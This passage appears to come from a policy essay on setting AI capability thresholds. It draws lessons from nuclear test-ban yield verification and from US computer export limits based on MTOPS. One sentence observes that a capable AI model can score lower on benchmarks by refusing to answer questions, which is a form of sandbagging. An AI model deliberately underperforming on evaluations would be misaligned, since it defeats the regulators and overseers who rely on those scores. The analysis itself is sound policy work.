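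Purpose is also easier to judge for a nerve agent than for an AI model. Schedule 1 chemicals have so few peaceful uses that a large stock of one is strong evidence of bad intent. But a developer usually builds a general-purpose model for lawful customers, and the same copy can help both a medical student and a terrorist. An outcome threshold for AI therefore has to be based on what the model enables people to do, whatever its developer intended. The ban by purpose was also easiest to apply after a poisoning, when investigators had samples, but an AI trigger is supposed to work before anyone is hurt.

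### Reading an explosion from a distance

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, more than 11 times the estimated force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty for well over a decade, but both said they would respect the limit.

Seismologists could easily detect a test of that size and tell it from an earthquake, but estimating its force, or yield, was "remarkably contentious", according to the 1988 conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*. The clearest account of the dispute is *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress.

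An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth. Seismologists measure the size of a particular wave on their instruments and correct it for distance and for the ground under each station. They average the results to get a magnitude, *M*, and then calculate the yield, *Y*, from a formula of this kind:

M = A + B × log(Y) + bias correction

The constants *A* and *B* come from explosions of known yield, mostly American tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of a wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, is on cold, solid rock that transmits waves well. The same explosion therefore looks about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude larger there. The bias correction is meant to remove this difference.

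The American constants were secret, but invented ones show how much the correction matters. Suppose that *A* is 4.0 and *B* is 0.8. A 150-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of 5.74. If the difference between the sites is 0.35, the same explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of 6.09. An analyst using the Nevada formula without a correction would estimate the yield at about 410 kilotons. With a correction of 0.25, the estimate would be 200 kilotons, still a third above the limit. A disagreement of 0.1 magnitude units over geology could therefore make a legal test look like a violation.

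### Accusations of cheating

In 1987 the Reagan administration reported that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had estimated yields above the treaty's limit of 150 kilotons, depending on the method. But the same method put roughly as many American tests above the limit. Measurements scatter around the true value, so if a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its tests will appear slightly over the limit.

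The estimates also depended on which waves seismologists used. Surface waves largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada, so geology distorts them less. The Office listed six big Soviet tests. For the largest, in December 1981, waves that pass through the Earth's interior gave an estimate of 176 kilotons, and averaging in the surface waves reduced it to 161. The six tests averaged 150 kilotons with surface waves included where available.

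Critics of the treaty had an argument that did not depend on the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the pattern of Soviet tests strongly suggested cheating. It pointed out that explosions in the same area share the same bias, so analysts can compare them accurately with one another. The largest tests in Kazakhstan had grown about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier ones were already at 150 kilotons, the later ones must have exceeded it.

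The comparison was sound, but nobody had shown that the earlier tests were at the limit. The Office noted that the Soviet Union might simply have moved its larger tests from its Arctic site to Kazakhstan. It also thought a country that was cheating would have been unlikely to let Americans calibrate the site there, since better calibration would expose past violations too. Overall, it concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit.

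American officials increased the bias correction in their yield formula several times on the advice of scientific panels. Each increase lowered the estimated yields of past explosions, which changed the evidence of compliance even though the treaty's limit stayed at 150 kilotons.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The two governments agreed to settle the argument by measuring the same explosions. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each country took its own measurements at both sites.

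The American method, CORRTEX, required an electrical cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable and shortened its working length. Instruments on the surface recorded how fast the cable shortened, and scientists calculated the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. Because the measurement was made near the bomb, it was not distorted by deep geology, as seismic readings taken a continent away had been.

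In 1990 the two countries completed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty finally came into force. According to van der Vink, who had directed the Office's study, and Paine, the negotiations also changed American attitudes to Soviet compliance. They argue that opponents of a test ban had misrepresented ordinary uncertainty as a fatal flaw in seismic monitoring. If so, better instruments alone might not have ended the dispute.

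On-site measurements of yield were still uncertain. The Office gave CORRTEX an uncertainty factor of 1.3, meaning 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 115 and 195 kilotons. It expected seismic methods to do equally well once scientists had calibrated them with a few explosions of known yield. On that view, the main benefit of going to the site was to correct the error that shifted every seismic reading in the same direction.

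Random error is less useful to a cheater, who cannot predict its direction. Suppose the uncertainty factor is 2 and there is no geological bias. A legal 150-kiloton test has a 2.5% chance of being measured at above 300 kilotons, and an illegal 200-kiloton test has about a 13% chance. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one such reading is 22% for a country that complies and 74% for one that cheats. A series of tests is therefore much better evidence than a single reading, although a country that complies could still be falsely accused.

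### What the 150-kiloton limit suggests for AI triggers

The treaty is evidence that people can still dispute a precise number if they measure it indirectly. A threshold of 70% on a biology test is just as precise, but the link between test scores and real attacks is much less certain than the link between seismic waves and explosions. Averaging several benchmarks reduces random error, as combining several kinds of seismic wave does, but it does not remove an error the benchmarks share, such as a harness that makes one company's models run out of tokens on every test.

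The 1988 remedy has two possible counterparts in AI regulation. Rival governments could run the same model side by side, each with its own harness, to see how much their methods differ. Regulators could also use the regular uplift trials that METR proposes to calibrate benchmarks, then estimate uplift from these cheaper tests between trials.

A nuclear explosion has a single yield, so better instruments bring the two sides' estimates closer to the true value. An AI model's result can depend on its token budget. For example, a model might fail a hacking task with 10 million tokens and complete it with 100 million, and both results would be correct for their budgets. The parties to an AI agreement would therefore have to set the test conditions, including the token budget, as part of the threshold.

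Benchmark thresholds for AI models are also easier to evade than limits on nuclear tests. Experts thought a country might muffle a nuclear test of less than 10 kilotons by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but they did not think this was feasible for much larger explosions. Even the most capable AI model can get a lower benchmark score if it refuses to answer questions or is given a small token budget.

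### A limit that followed the market

For American export controls on computers, by contrast, the measurement was fairly simple, but officials had trouble explaining what the number was for. The controls measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from a machine's specifications. Exporters needed a government licence to sell computers above the MTOPS limit to countries such as China and Russia.

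The table gives the limits for military buyers in those countries. Civilian buyers had higher limits until August 2000, when the two sets of limits became the same. Each duration runs until the next announced change.

| Date of change | Limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 6 months |
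| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 12 months |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 4 years 3 months |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New metric |

The limit rose 95-fold in the six years to January 2002, doubling every 11 months on average. The four limits announced from July 1999 to January 2001 lasted an average of seven and a half months. Some were in use for even less time, because Congress required a waiting period before a change took effect. According to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002), the increase announced in August 2000 did not take full effect until the fiscal year that began that October. The next increase came about three months later.

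In 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance". The new measure multiplies the number of high-precision calculations a machine can perform per second, in trillions, by a weight that depends on the type of processor. For ordinary processors the weight is 0.3, so a machine reaches the limit of 0.75 at 2.5 trillion such calculations per second. The two formulas count different operations, so the old limits cannot be converted to the new measure by a fixed ratio. The same problem arises when one benchmark replaces another, because scores on the old one cannot be directly compared with scores on the new one.

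### What the auditors objected to

Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), criticised these changes in a series of reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the 1996 increase relied on a Stanford University study that had concluded, without adequate evidence, that powerful computers were too widely available to control. The study also did not assess how countries of concern could use the computers for military purposes. After the increase, exporters shipped computers to China and Russia without licences, 17 of them illegally by GAO's count.

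By February 2000, GAO had a more basic complaint, that the government had never clearly stated which national security interests it was protecting by controlling computers at each performance level. Without such a statement, nobody could tell whether a new limit was too high. Officials kept justifying higher limits by pointing to the computers on sale.

The government's reports on the 2000 increases also considered only the speed of individual computers, although a buyer could link several machines into a cluster. GAO found that the clusters available to other countries already exceeded the new limits. When President Bush raised the limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, GAO again found that the justification focused on availability and left out several required issues, including the effect of allowing unrestricted exports of computers with speeds between the old and new limits.

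There was a reasonable case for raising the limits. If a foreign buyer can get an equally fast computer elsewhere, refusing a licence costs an American company a sale and protects nobody. But a control can stop working while the computers it covers remain dangerous. A weapons calculation that needed 10,000 MTOPS in 1996 was no less dangerous in 2002, when more machines could perform it.

### What the export limits suggest for AI triggers

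Regulators who set a score threshold could avoid GAO's main objection by publishing what they think a model can do at that score and which harm concerns them. An official who later wanted to raise the threshold would have to say whether the original estimate was wrong, whether new defences had reduced the danger, or whether similar models were already available. The availability of similar models might justify dropping a restriction on one model, but not reporting that the model was safe.

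An outcome threshold can also rise with the market, as the export limit did, if its baseline includes every model already on sale, but a fixed baseline prevents this.

Clusters probably have a counterpart in AI too. A user could combine several models that are each below a threshold, or add tools the developer did not test, and get a system that performs above it. Testing each model alone would not detect this.

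Computer export controls are a closer precedent for compute thresholds than for benchmark scores, because manufacturers calculated MTOPS from specifications, not from a test that could be saturated or contaminated. The controls also differed in purpose, since they were partly meant to preserve an American military advantage over potential adversaries. A limit with that purpose should rise as everyone's computers improve, but a limit on dangerous capabilities has no such reason to rise.
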